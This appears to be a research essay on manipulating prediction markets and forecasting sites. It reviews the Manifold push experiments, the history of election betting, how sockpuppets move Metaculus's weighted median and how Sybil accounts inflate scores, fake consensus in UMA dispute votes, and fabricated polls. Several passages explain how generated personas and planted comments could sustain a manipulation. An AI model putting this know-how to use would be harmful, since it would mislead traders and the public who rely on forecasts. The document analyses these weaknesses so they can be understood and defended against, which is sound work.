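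Prices reverted more in busier markets. Within a week, they reverted by 51 percent in markets where someone had traded during the day before the push, compared with 19 percent in the rest. They reverted by 33 percent in markets with an above-median number of traders, 37 percent in the quarter of markets with the most traders, and 17 percent in markets below the median. About 9 percent of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up a second probability. Prices on these questions reverted by 47 percent, compared with 23 percent for the others. The differences for Metaculus and the number of traders are significant only at the 10 percent level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But Rasooly and Rozzi found that the push had some lasting effect in every subgroup they checked.

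They also built a model that helps explain why reversion was incomplete. In the basic simulation, 11 traders with equal wealth have fixed beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. An outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55, and the traders then adjust their bets one at a time. Only about 40 percent of the push disappears. The rest remains because the traders are cautious and have limited money, and because the outsider's purchase stays in the market as if one more optimist had joined. With more traders, more money is available to oppose the push, and more of the push reverts.

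The model also lets traders learn from the price. A trader who starts with belief π and sees price *p* moves to a new belief:

*new belief* = λ × *p* + (1 − λ) × π

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much traders trust the market. They ignore the price at λ = 0 and adopt it as their own belief at λ = 1, in which case the price does not revert after the push.

In late 2024 Manifold introduced a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem at about one dollar per unit. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Sweepcash markets, which addresses the possible objection that people are careless with a play currency. They moved each price by 4 points, up or down. The average push cost $15.72, the most expensive one $175, and all of them together $1,729.

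Prices again partly reverted, but those in the two groups still differed on every day for which the researchers had data. Reversion seemed faster than in the first experiment, but Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with a trade in the previous day, reversion was similar, at 43 percent for Sweepcash and 51 percent for mana. Manifold ended Sweepcash in February 2025, so the researchers had complete data for only six days.

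Moving a Sweepcash market by 4 points cost about $16, while moving Kalshi's Vance contract by 3 points would have cost almost 2,000 times as much. Rasooly and Rozzi think that, if anything, they understate how vulnerable markets are, because they bet the same amount once in each market, while a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the size. But they doubt that a very large price change would last, since other traders would not believe the new price.

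### Racetracks, Wall Street and Iowa

Before this experiment, researchers generally believed that manipulation failed quickly. In an early test, *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at horse races, where the odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse. He then cancelled the bets and compared each horse with another that had similar odds. The bets visibly changed the odds, but other bettors' reactions roughly offset one another, apparently because some took the bets as a sign of inside information and others did not. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and the effect was gone within about 20. Cancelled bets are a weaker form of manipulation than bets left in place, and a race is decided within the hour.

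*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) provides the broadest historical evidence, covering three election markets. The oldest was in New York, where people bet openly on elections from 1880 to 1944. Betting peaked in 1916 at $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives took part, and the parties had a reason to try to move the odds because newspapers printed them almost daily.

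Rhode and Strumpf found 19 accusations of outright manipulation in newspapers and compared the odds before and after each one. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 cents on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. It rose by about 12 cents over two days around alleged Democratic attacks, then dropped back sharply. Prices changed little or not at all around accusations of fake bets between confederates. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, prices were still above their earlier range five days after Democratic attacks, which suggests that odds in smaller races were easier to move. A newspaper accusation does not prove that anyone manipulated the odds, and real news could explain some of the movement.

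The second market was TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. On October 15, 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within three minutes. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's large trades had caused the drop. Three minutes after the selling ended, Rhode and Strumpf could no longer statistically distinguish the price from its earlier level. The effect of a smaller attack a month earlier took about 45 minutes to disappear. The October trader put in about $20,000 and would have lost just over 10 percent of it by buying the contracts back at once. The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement cost about $200,000, covered the episode, so an operator looking for publicity might have considered it a success.

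The third study was an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, during the 2000 presidential race. One of the researchers made 11 planned trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the side. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2 percent of all trading. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily check for news. In the half hour after a trade began, the price rose by an average of 4 percent. Half of the increase disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

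The Iowa market had two contracts on the same race, one on who would win the popular vote and one on each candidate's share of it. If traders had taken a manipulator's push to the price of one contract as news about the election, the price of the other should have moved too. It hardly moved, which suggests that they did not.

Rhode and Strumpf concluded that prices could not be systematically manipulated for more than a short time. That is hard to reconcile with the Manifold results, but the two studies looked at different kinds of markets. Rhode and Strumpf studied presidential races, which have polls, newspaper coverage and many people who follow them closely, as the Metaculus questions did on a smaller scale. Most of the Manifold markets had a few dozen traders and no other source of information.

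The Iowa experiment was also too small to detect a modest lasting effect. Half of the price change remained after two hours, but with only 11 trades the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 Manifold markets, which let them detect a gap of a few points after two months.

Other attempts are less well documented. According to Free Systems, a large order on Intrade, another online exchange, pushed Mitt Romney's price from just under 41 cents to nearly 49 on October 23, 2012, and the price quickly fell back. Before Berlin's 1999 state election, the local headquarters of the Free Democrats emailed party members, urging them to buy the party's contracts in a newspaper's prediction market. The price implied 4.23 percent of the vote, and the email explained that many citizens took it for a poll result. These buyers were real people with their own accounts, but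 an operator with enough sockpuppets could have bought the contracts without recruiting anyone.

### Can a manipulator make a market more accurate?

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that a manipulator's trades can make the price more accurate. People who know something about an event make money from people who trade for other reasons, including manipulators. The more money a manipulator is likely to lose, the more others can earn by researching the question and betting against the manipulator. In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders do not know which price the manipulator wants. They adjust for the target they expect, so the manipulator's average target does not affect the price. Greater uncertainty about the target raises the reward for being informed, which can make the price more accurate than it would have been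 without the manipulator.

In a laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an extra incentive to push the price up (*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, 2006). Those traders bid more, but the others seem to have anticipated this and changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. The market was about as accurate as it was without manipulators.

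The argument depends on correction being profitable enough to attract someone. In the thin Manifold market, the expected reward for correcting a 5-point push is half a mana, which will not make anyone spend an hour on research. If the market price is itself the best available information about a question, potential correctors also have no basis for trading against it. Those who do know better need enough money to act on what they know, and enough time to do so before someone reads or uses the distorted price.

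Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013). They found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could destroy its value as a forecast and mislead people who relied on it. In the 2026 simulation by Smart and colleagues, a rich trader with a biased view could also shift the price temporarily. The shift was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd and learned slowly.

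Laboratory experiments and simulations are weak evidence of how often this happens. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory traders are typically students betting on abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that researchers can usually run only a handful of markets. In a simulation, the researcher decides how much traders copy one another.

### A million dollars on Spencer Pratt

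Kalshi says its own markets correct themselves much faster. In August 2026, after a man released fake election polls, the company pointed to a market related to the Los Angeles mayoral primary, where a trader had bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate and former reality television star. Kalshi said the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026).

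The claim is plausible for a busy market, where automated traders could post new offers within seconds of a large purchase. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See Bass-Pratt Runoff Taking Shape For Los Angeles Mayor* counted $51 million of trading on Kalshi in a related market on who would win the mayoral election in November. The result would also count against Rasooly and Rozzi's conjecture that pushes might last longer in high-value markets because they cost more to undo and look more like the work of someone with real information.

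But it is a single trade, chosen by a company that was defending election betting at the time. The news report does not give the price before the purchase, the size of the move, or whether the trader bought all at once. A better test would cover every large one-sided purchase over some period, including those whose effect on the price lasted.

The nine-second figure also measures only how quickly a jump disappears. A trader who keeps buying whenever the price is about to fall can hold it up without causing a jump. And a price that returns to its earlier level may still be wrong. As officials counted the votes in June, Kalshi reported that Pratt's chance of reaching the runoff had dropped from 82 to 23 percent. The count can explain that drop without any manipulation, but the drop does mean that the earlier price was a poor benchmark.

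There is less independent evidence about thin real-money markets in 2026 than about famous races. The Sweepcash pushes, which averaged $16, are the closest we have to a controlled measurement in dollars, and Manifold has since closed its Sweepcash markets. We can infer little about thin markets from Kalshi's figure.

### Adding planted messages

Traders who see a price jump have to guess why it happened. A buyer may know something, or may just have a lot of money and a strong opinion. In 2024, several Polymarket accounts, including one called "Fredi9999", bet heavily on Trump, and outside observers suspected an attempt to skew the odds. Polymarket investigated and concluded that one person had placed the bets based on personal views about the election, according to The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*. That person, a French investor, had commissioned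 private polls, which other traders could not have known from the price.

Planted messages could give traders a false explanation for a price move. Suppose a trader believes that an event has a 50 percent chance and sees the price jump to 55. If the trader ignores the price (λ = 0), they expect to make 5 points per share by selling yes shares at 55. If they give the price half the weight (λ = 0.5), their estimate rises to 52.5 and the expected profit halves. Now suppose several sockpuppets have argued in the comments that the event is more likely than people think, raising the trader's own estimate to 55. The trader no longer has a reason to sell, and the price stays at 55.

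The price can in turn make the messages more convincing. One of the NEI Webworld group, for example, cited heavy trading in the stock as evidence of a takeover. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* describes a similar loop for elections. A large trade moves the odds, social media or the press presents the move as momentum, and the attention may push the price further in the trader's favor.

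If this works, a language model could also save an operator money on trading. The first purchase would cost the same, but fewer people would trade against it, so the operator would spend less to keep the price up. This would matter most where readers have no other source of information and traders already have very little to gain by correcting the price.

Planted comments could also backfire, because a burst of comments draws attention to a market, including from people who may know better. On Manifold, prices reverted by 31 percent within a week in markets with an above-median number of comments, and by 16 percent in the others. Those comments came from ordinary users, so they mostly indicate how many people cared about the question. They don't show whether planted comments would attract traders who would correct the price or keep them away.

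Nobody appears to have tested bets and comments together. Rasooly and Rozzi mention "manipulation through buzz", meaning comments intended to move the price, as a subject for future work. Their design could be extended to test this by adding groups of markets that receive comments alone or comments together with a bet. An ethics board might find that harder to approve, because the researchers would have to mislead real traders in writing as well as with their bets.

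## Moving a forecast where new accounts are free

In a prediction market, an operator has to pay each time they push the price, even if planted comments make the effect last longer. Forecasting sites charge nothing, so the formula that combines the forecasts determines how far a group of sockpuppets can move the published number.

### Medians and recency

The simplest robust formula is the *median*, the middle value when the forecasts are in order. Suppose 200 members' forecasts on a question are spread evenly from 30 to 70 percent, so the median is 50 percent. If an operator adds 20 sockpuppets that forecast 100 percent, the median rises to 52 percent. With 100 sockpuppets, it rises to 60 percent. With more than 200, the middle forecast is a fake one, and the median jumps to 100 percent.

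An average would move further, to 54.5 percent with 20 sockpuppets and 66.7 percent with 100. A median depends only on how many forecasts lie on each side of it, so the operator gains nothing from entering an extreme number.

Metaculus uses a median too, but newer forecasts count for more. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site keeps each member's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives each a weight that grows with its number *n*:

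*weight* = exp(√*n*)

The term exp means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The weights let the published number, called the Community Prediction, follow the news even if most members never return to update. They also make it much easier for a few new accounts to move it. The 200 forecasts in the example have the same total weight as about 27 copies of the newest one. If 20 sockpuppets then submit forecasts, those forecasts make up slightly more than half of the total weight.

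| Sockpuppets at 100% | Plain median | Recency-weighted median | Median with new accounts at one-tenth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.5% | 54% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 51% | 59% | 50.1% |
| 20 | 52% | 100% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 60% | 100% | 51% |

The third column assumes that the sockpuppets forecast last and that members' estimates do not depend on when they made them. The column agrees with Metaculus's rule of thumb that, on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them have to forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially. For 200 forecasters, that is about 14.

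The same weights make the effect fade as new forecasts arrive. If ten sockpuppets push the number to 59 percent and ten new members then enter forecasts spread evenly from 30 to 70, it falls back to about 55.5. If nobody else forecasts, it stays at 59 until forecasts start to expire. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10 percent of the question's lifetime unless the member reaffirms it, so on a one-year question an operator who kept the default setting would have to return about every five weeks. But the rule also removes the forecasts of members who have lost interest, which leaves fewer forecasts for the operator to outweigh.

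Twenty accounts that all jump to 100 percent would be conspicuous, and Metaculus can suspend them. The table describes the formula before anyone intervenes.

### Weighting by track record

A site can also give more weight to members whose past forecasts were accurate. In the last column of the table, each established member has a weight of 1 and each new account a weight of 0.1, so 20 sockpuppets count as much as two established members and move the median by only 0.2 points.

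The protection is weaker when many of the real members are new as well. If only 50 of the 200 have a track record, the other 150 also count as a tenth each, and the members' total weight is 65 instead of 200. Twenty sockpuppets then move the median by 0.6 points, and 100 move it by about 3.

Metaculus used to publish a second number of this kind, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to calibrate and weight each member's forecasts, but deprecated it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The weights added almost no accuracy, but the comparison would not reflect their value against sockpuppets unless somebody had attacked the site.

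The Good Judgment Project, the research program behind Good Judgment Open, also gave more weight to forecasters who had good track records and updated often, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. Its algorithm then *extremized* the combined forecast, meaning that it pushed the forecast towards 0 or 100 percent. In Philip Tetlock's account, 70 percent might become 85, which is about the result of squaring the odds. Squaring the odds turns a median of 52 percent into 54, and one of 60 into 69, so extremizing would nearly double the shift an operator achieved in the example.

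The project extremized more when its forecasters were more diverse. The usual reasoning is that when people with different information agree, each has seen only part of the evidence. Generated personas with different professions and writing styles might look like such a crowd, although the algorithm had a record of each forecaster's accuracy and new accounts would have had none.

Both organizations also have a select group of forecasters that new accounts cannot simply join. Metaculus hires Pro Forecasters, who need at least 75 resolved questions and a year of experience. Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters" from the top 2 percent of Good Judgment Open, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021).

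Building a respectable track record may take time but little skill. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that someone who copied the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Metaculus has since replaced the points system they described, but copying an accurate median still produces accurate forecasts, and an operator would not need a language model to do it.

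### Extra accounts that improve a score

Some operators might not care about the published forecast. Sites often score members against one another, so a member can look better by making the others worse. Sempere and Lawsen call this a classic *Sybil attack*, the computer-science term for an attack that uses many false identities.

Suppose an event happens after one member gave it 80 percent and ten others gave it 70. The first member's Brier score is 0.04 and the others' is 0.09, an advantage of 0.05. If the first member had also used ten sockpuppets to forecast 20 percent, the average score of the other accounts would have been 0.365 and the advantage 0.325, more than six times as large. As a side effect, the average forecast would have dropped from 71 to 47 percent. The other ten members also gain from the bad forecasts, so the tactic works best on questions that few rivals have answered.

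The 2026 contest that Astral Codex Ten runs with Metaculus has a modest prize pool of $10,000. Its rule of one entry per person protects that money only if Metaculus notices a person's extra accounts.

A scoring system can remove the incentive to open extra accounts if forecasters put money behind their forecasts. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) proposes a mechanism in which each player's payoff depends on a wager. In its example, a player who splits into two identities earns the same total as with one, and the other player's profit does not change. This can't work on sites where members stake nothing, because they have no wager to split.

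### Persuading the members

An operator can also try to change what real members think, without adding fake forecasts to the count. Metaculus encourages honest influence of this kind. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* describes comments as a feedback loop in which forecasters learn from one another and refine their estimates.

Persuading a real member moves a plain median more than adding a sockpuppet does. With the same 200 members, 20 sockpuppets at 100 percent raise the median by 2 points. If planted comments instead persuade 20 members to move from below the median to well above it, the median rises by 4 points, because each of them removes a forecast from below and adds one above. On Metaculus, their updates also count as the newest forecasts. Weighting by track record doesn't protect against this, since the persuaded members have real records.

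Planted comments may have few honest ones to compete with. Sempere and Lawsen found that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open came with a blank comment. The top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7 and 60 percent of the questions they answered, with a median of about 9 percent. A useful comment helps rivals for the same prize, and one of these forecasters admitted to commenting less over time for this reason.

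Metaculus now gives medals for comments and features six each week on its site and in an email. It ranks comments mostly by upvotes and by votes from readers who say the comment changed their mind. If votes from sockpuppets count, an operator could use them to promote a planted comment. New members must wait 12 hours before commenting, which deters spammers in a hurry but not someone planning to influence a question that stays open for a year.

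On a forecasting site, language models seem most useful to an operator for writing comments. A fake forecast is a single number and takes no effort to write, but a comment has to convince readers who know the subject and like finding mistakes. Sempere and Lawsen noted that other forecasters can and will point out the flaws in a weak argument. In 2021 they did not consider misleading comments an urgent problem, though they thought this might be only because the competitions were small.

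### Does seeing other people's estimates make a crowd worse?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, by Lorenz, Rauhut and two colleagues (2011). They asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Between rounds, some people saw the average of the other participants' answers, some saw all of the answers, and a control group saw neither.

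Seeing other answers moved people's estimates closer together but made the group as a whole no more accurate. The range narrowed so much that the true value tended to fall near its edge, which would mislead an outsider who used the range as a guide. People also grew more confident, although they had no reason to.

Narrowing can hinder or help an operator. If the 200 members' forecasts had converged to between 45 and 55 percent, 20 sockpuppets would raise a plain median by only half a point. But if an early planted forecast or comment had shifted where members converged, the wrong median would be just as hard to move. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens because the first forecasts might otherwise bias later ones.

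Other research disagrees about how general the harm is. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) called the result surprising because an earlier study by Rowe, Wright and McColl had found that showing people statistics or arguments from the rest of their group improved accuracy. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the 2011 result in a simple mathematical model and concluded that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with. Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* supports the more pessimistic view for decisions that people make one after another, which is closer to how members arrive at a forecasting question.

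In the 2011 experiment, the estimates people saw came from other participants, who were trying to get the answer right. An operator's forecasts and comments would all be deliberately wrong in the same direction. If even honest feedback sometimes fails to help, dishonest feedback should do worse, but the experiment didn't measure how much worse, or test whether experienced forecasters would be misled.

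### Play money

Manifold is between the two kinds of site, since its members trade but each new account comes with 1,000 mana. That balance can move the price from 50 to 80 percent in a market where the program holds 1,000 shares of each kind, and to 99 percent in the thin market with 100 of each. Other traders can then bet against the price, but in the experiment on Manifold they often left part of a small push in place.

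New accounts have moved a Manifold price without any deception. In the summer of 2023, many people came from Twitter to bet that LK-99, a material announced by Korean researchers, was a room-temperature superconductor. For about a week their bets outweighed those of experienced traders, and the price was far too optimistic. These were presumably real enthusiasts, but the same bets from fake accounts would have moved the price just as far.

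Two other motives for extra accounts on Manifold, collecting the starting balance repeatedly and starting afresh after losing it, have little to do with the forecast. Nobody appears to have counted how often users have done either, and the only evidence is anecdotal.

The market that gave the strongest reason to open extra accounts was probably "Whales vs. Minnows", created by a user named Isaac King. Its outcome depended on the number of traders on each side, not on an outside event. A whale (a user with a large balance) counted as one trader, and so did a minnow with a few mana. An extra account, worth 1,000 mana in other markets, therefore added a vote in this one. It is unknown whether sockpuppets affected the result, and a count of traders does not distinguish them from friends who were talked into signing up.

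Manifold also used to pay generous bonuses to people who created popular markets. Creators now supply the liquidity themselves and earn a share of trading fees, so an operator who trades in their own market from a second account loses part of each fee to Manifold.

A play-money forecast can be worth manipulating because people may cite it in political arguments. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes a market on Manifold, where the starting money is free, about Kamala Harris's chances of winning with different running mates. The market was badly flawed, but the commentator Matthew Yglesias cited it as a reason for Harris to court Republicans who opposed Trump.

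### Declared bots and undeclared ones

Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default and labels any aggregate that includes them. In February 2026, it moved AI forecasting to a separate home, FutureEval, which runs tournaments for bots. As of May 2026, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in all four quarterly tournaments that compared them, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), though the bots were steadily improving.

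All of this depends on the bot's owner registering it as a bot. A generated persona is registered as a person, so its forecasts go into the Community Prediction with everyone else's. Metaculus can't simply ban accounts whose forecasts or comments look machine-made, because its competition rules let people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. From outside, a member who relies heavily on a language model could look identical to a sockpuppet run by one, even though only the member's account has a separate person behind it.

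A search of scientific preprints, which did not cover news reports, found no documented case of generated personas moving a forecast on a forecasting site. Sempere and Lawsen describe sockpuppets as a weakness in the scoring but give no real example. The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for stocks, because the SEC caught Lebed and the NEI group through brokerage records, and an operator on a forecasting site makes no trades. If a handful of accounts had moved the forecast on an obscure question by five points, the other members would probably have assumed that some people disagreed with them.

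## Fake consensus and false news around prediction markets

An operator who cannot hold a price where they want it may still be able to influence how the question is decided. On Polymarket's international exchange, disputed questions go to a vote among holders of the UMA token, who can read one another's arguments in comment threads before voting. An operator can also spread false news while people are still trading. Reporters have documented false news around prediction markets much better than fake consensus in disputes, but little of that news seems to have come from sockpuppets.

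### How UMA settles a dispute

Once an event is over, somebody proposes an outcome for the market. If nobody objects within a set period, the proposal stands, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). If somebody objects, people who have *staked* UMA tokens (locked them into the voting system) vote on the outcome. UMA weights each vote by the number of tokens behind it, so an operator gains no voting power by splitting a stake among ten accounts.

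Voters have 24 hours to submit an encrypted vote and another 24 to reveal it. UMA hides the votes so that people decide independently, according to its *DVM 2.0 FAQ*. An answer needs the support of at least 65 percent of all staked tokens. Otherwise the question goes to another round.

UMA has no answer key, so it treats the voters' consensus as correct. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a voter loses 0.1 percent of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, and those who voted with the majority share the forfeited tokens. Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens, everyone votes, and 95 percent of the staked tokens back the same answer. The voter gains about half a token by voting with the majority and loses 10 by voting against it.

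The design relies on a *Schelling point*, the answer people tend to settle on when they have to agree without talking to each other. For a question of fact, this should normally be the truth. If each voter expects the others to vote truthfully, a truthful vote is also the most profitable.

The same reasoning applies to a false answer that everyone expects to win. A voter who thinks a market should resolve to No, but expects most of the others to vote Yes, does better financially by voting Yes. An operator therefore only has to convince voters that the others will probably vote Yes, not that Yes is right. A thread in which nearly everyone argues for Yes is evidence that the others will vote that way.

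UMA hosts these threads on Discord, a chat platform, and anyone can post in them. They often reflect the community's consensus and help voters decide, according to *The Discussion Phase* in Polymarket Guide, which is written by users. Voters face four or more disputes in each voting cycle, and sometimes more than ten, according to the same guide's *Solo Voting vs. Voting Pools*. A voter who missed a month of two-day cycles with four disputes each would lose about 6 percent of their stake. Voters who are short of time and have to judge that many unfamiliar questions have good reason to rely on the threads.

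UMA's *Voter Guide* warns voters that commenters may try to influence the vote for their own profit, and tells them to verify any claim independently. It also suggests comparing an intended vote with the market's odds, and doing extra research before voting against strong odds. This advice could give an operator of fake accounts a second way to influence voters, because buying contracts for an answer during a dispute makes that answer look more widely accepted.

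### The minerals deal

In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether the United States and Ukraine would sign a deal on Ukraine's minerals before the end of the month. No deal was signed, but UMA's voters settled the market as Yes. DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* is the most detailed account, and it mixes established facts with claims from anonymous sources.

The result is known to be false, and a bettor admitted to DL News that he had proposed the Yes outcome. He denied winning by cheating, arguing that the US Treasury Secretary had said on television that a deal was coming the next day, and that the deal's later collapse did not change the fact that it had been announced. According to a pseudonymous investigator, the wallet that made the proposal had bet $200,000 on Yes.

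The remaining claims are allegations. An anonymous source with direct knowledge of the matter told DL News that someone deliberately proposed Yes on a weekend, when fewer people would be watching. After another bettor disputed the proposal, people allegedly flooded the discussion thread with messages urging voters to choose Yes. DL News first reported that these messages said a deal had been signed, then corrected the story to say only that they encouraged a Yes vote. The correction matters because people can honestly argue for a generous reading of the rules, even if they own contracts. Such a message counts as planted when its author poses as a neutral observer or as several people.

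Nobody has shown how many people wrote the messages. None of the accusations involves AI, and a few people could easily have typed the messages by hand.

### Allegations of coordinated posting

In the summer of 2025, four Polymarket users told DL News that several wealthy bettors appeared to be working together to swing disputed markets. They said the group looked for questions that could reasonably go either way, then posted in Polymarket's comments, on Discord and on social media, often from several accounts at once, to make their preferred outcome look like the consensus.

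One person cited the markets on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public by a certain date. Bettors had argued over his outfit at a NATO event, in a dispute that DL News put at $14 million. The dispute shows how vague a market's question can be, but DL News could not confirm that the accused bettors had influenced the result.

DL News found its four sources credible because they told the same story, did not seem to be working together, and had no financial reason to talk. Several other bettors blamed their losses on an invite-only Discord channel with about 50 members. DL News could not verify that members of the channel coordinated, but it found that wallets belonging to prominent members had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost money in them.

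These winnings are weak evidence, because people who read a market's rules closely and know how UMA's voters tend to interpret them would also win most disputes. They might well discuss the disputes in a private channel too.

The two bettors the sources named denied coordinating to influence outcomes or using multiple accounts on Discord or Polymarket. One called the idea an "urban legend", and both accused other groups of doing it. One had been among the ten biggest winners in seven recently disputed markets, but he did not consider this evidence of wrongdoing. He said members of the channel regularly disagreed about how a market should resolve.

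There is better evidence that voters feel pressure to conform. DL News saw a screenshot in which a UMA voter admitted voting against their own view of how a market should have resolved. In chat logs, another token holder said that prominent bettors frequently asked for votes that matched their bets. In 26 of the previous 30 disputes, at least 95 percent of the votes had gone to the winning answer. Voters could be following one another, but we would also expect such agreement if most disputes are easy, since someone about to lose a bet might dispute a clear outcome in the hope of getting lucky.

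UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, rejected the criticism. He said that UMA's rules encourage people to vote for what they believe, and that voters expect to be "walking into a den of snakes". He added that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are generally treated with suspicion. He said his team did not know of any bettors contacting voters directly, but did see more spam in the comments and was working on solutions.

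Fifty real people who own the same contracts could produce the same one-sided thread as one operator with fifty accounts. They would mislead voters if they hid their financial interest, but they would not be sockpuppets. Telling the two cases apart would require records that link the accounts to one person, and DL News published none.

### What has changed since

In May 2025, UMA began showing voters the clarifications that Polymarket adds to a market's rules. From September 2025, Polymarket could also limit who may propose an outcome. An address needed at least five proposals in the previous six months, with 95 percent of them accurate. UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent from August to the first month of the new system. Some of the drop could come from a different mix of questions.

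Anyone can still dispute a proposal, and disputes still go to the voters. The list might not have stopped the minerals proposal. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* explains that the list is meant to limit proposals to people with an accurate record, whether or not they are known or trusted. A bettor could have such a record and also own a lot of contracts.

UMA also uses a language model to summarize the comments on a dispute for voters. The model removes duplicate arguments, which is useful when somebody has spammed a thread, according to UMA's *Discord Summaries*. Twenty accounts that repeated one argument would presumably add only one point to the summary. But the model does not check facts, so a false claim could appear next to true ones. Twenty generated personas that each made a different argument would also be harder to condense, and writing them would take an operator little extra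 effort. Voters can still read the original comments, which show how many accounts argued for each side but not how many people were behind them.

None of these changes affects the incentive to vote with the expected majority. Polymarket also still depends on UMA. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a contract that connects UMA's system to the second version of Polymarket's system.

Disputes over market outcomes continued in June 2026, when traders with $345 million in a market on a peace deal with Iran could not agree on whether an interim agreement met the requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The next month, two investors sued Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin. They say that Strategy disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing, yet the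 market resolved to No (Haberler, 2026, *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes what appears to be the same lawsuit as alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth is open to manipulation. The dispute over the filing does not by itself suggest that anyone planted messages.

### Three invented polls

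False news can make money sooner than a disputed resolution, because the operator only needs other traders to believe it long enough to buy. Many people suspected such a scheme in August 2026, when Median Strategies, a previously unknown firm, admitted that it had made up its election polls.

Median published a poll of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor that put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who then won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Its Los Angeles poll showed the mayor, Karen Bass, almost 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, and its Nevada poll had the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, leading by five.

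Bass's campaign shared the Los Angeles poll as a sign that it was "gaining momentum", and the California Post covered it. Social media accounts that collect polls also passed on Median's numbers. The campaign deleted its post after the Los Angeles Times exposed the firm, but pointed out that several news outlets had reported the poll.

ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reported that the databases that did some checking left the polls out. The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne both asked Median basic questions, such as who ran the firm, and got no answer. Mary Radcliffe, who runs research at FiftyPlusOne, said her method was not infallible, since Median could have made up plausible answers. A language model could help a fake pollster do this, because writing a convincing description of a survey that never took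 place is much easier than conducting one.

Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, was behind the polls. He told The Guardian that he built the website with AI and ran the operation alone, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. Axios presents the episode as part of an AI-enabled flood of fabricated content, but the website is the only part that Prakash is reported to have made with AI. Fake polls are also older than language models. In 2010, the blog Daily Kos said that Research 2000, a firm it had hired, had supplied fraudulent ones.

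Prakash said that he wanted to see whether fake polls could spread, and that he had placed no bets on the races. Median's website had said the same of everyone involved, according to PBS Wisconsin. The American Prospect saw no reason to trust this, and argued that the only motive for inventing polls would be to game a prediction market. The trading records that have come to light do not support that opinion.

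Prakash has a Kalshi account. Two people with direct knowledge of his trades told NPR that Kalshi had found no bets on the races he invented polls for, and a Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, Michigan Public reported. The Kalshi check is stronger because Kalshi has its customers' names. Polymarket's international exchange lets people trade anonymously, so a search for his name there could miss a wallet he controlled, though no evidence suggests he had one.

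Kalshi said the episode showed the value of election markets. According to a spokesman, news outlets and campaigns treated a fake poll as real while the markets "barely reacted at all", because traders lose money when they act on bad information. The company also cited the Pratt trade, but the report gave no prices from before and after the polls.

Even if the prices did stay still, that could be because Median's poll matched what Kalshi's traders already thought. They considered Crowley a long shot before he won, and a poll that confirms traders' views should not move the price much, whether or not they believe the poll. Testing whether a market filters out false information would require a fake poll that contradicted the price.

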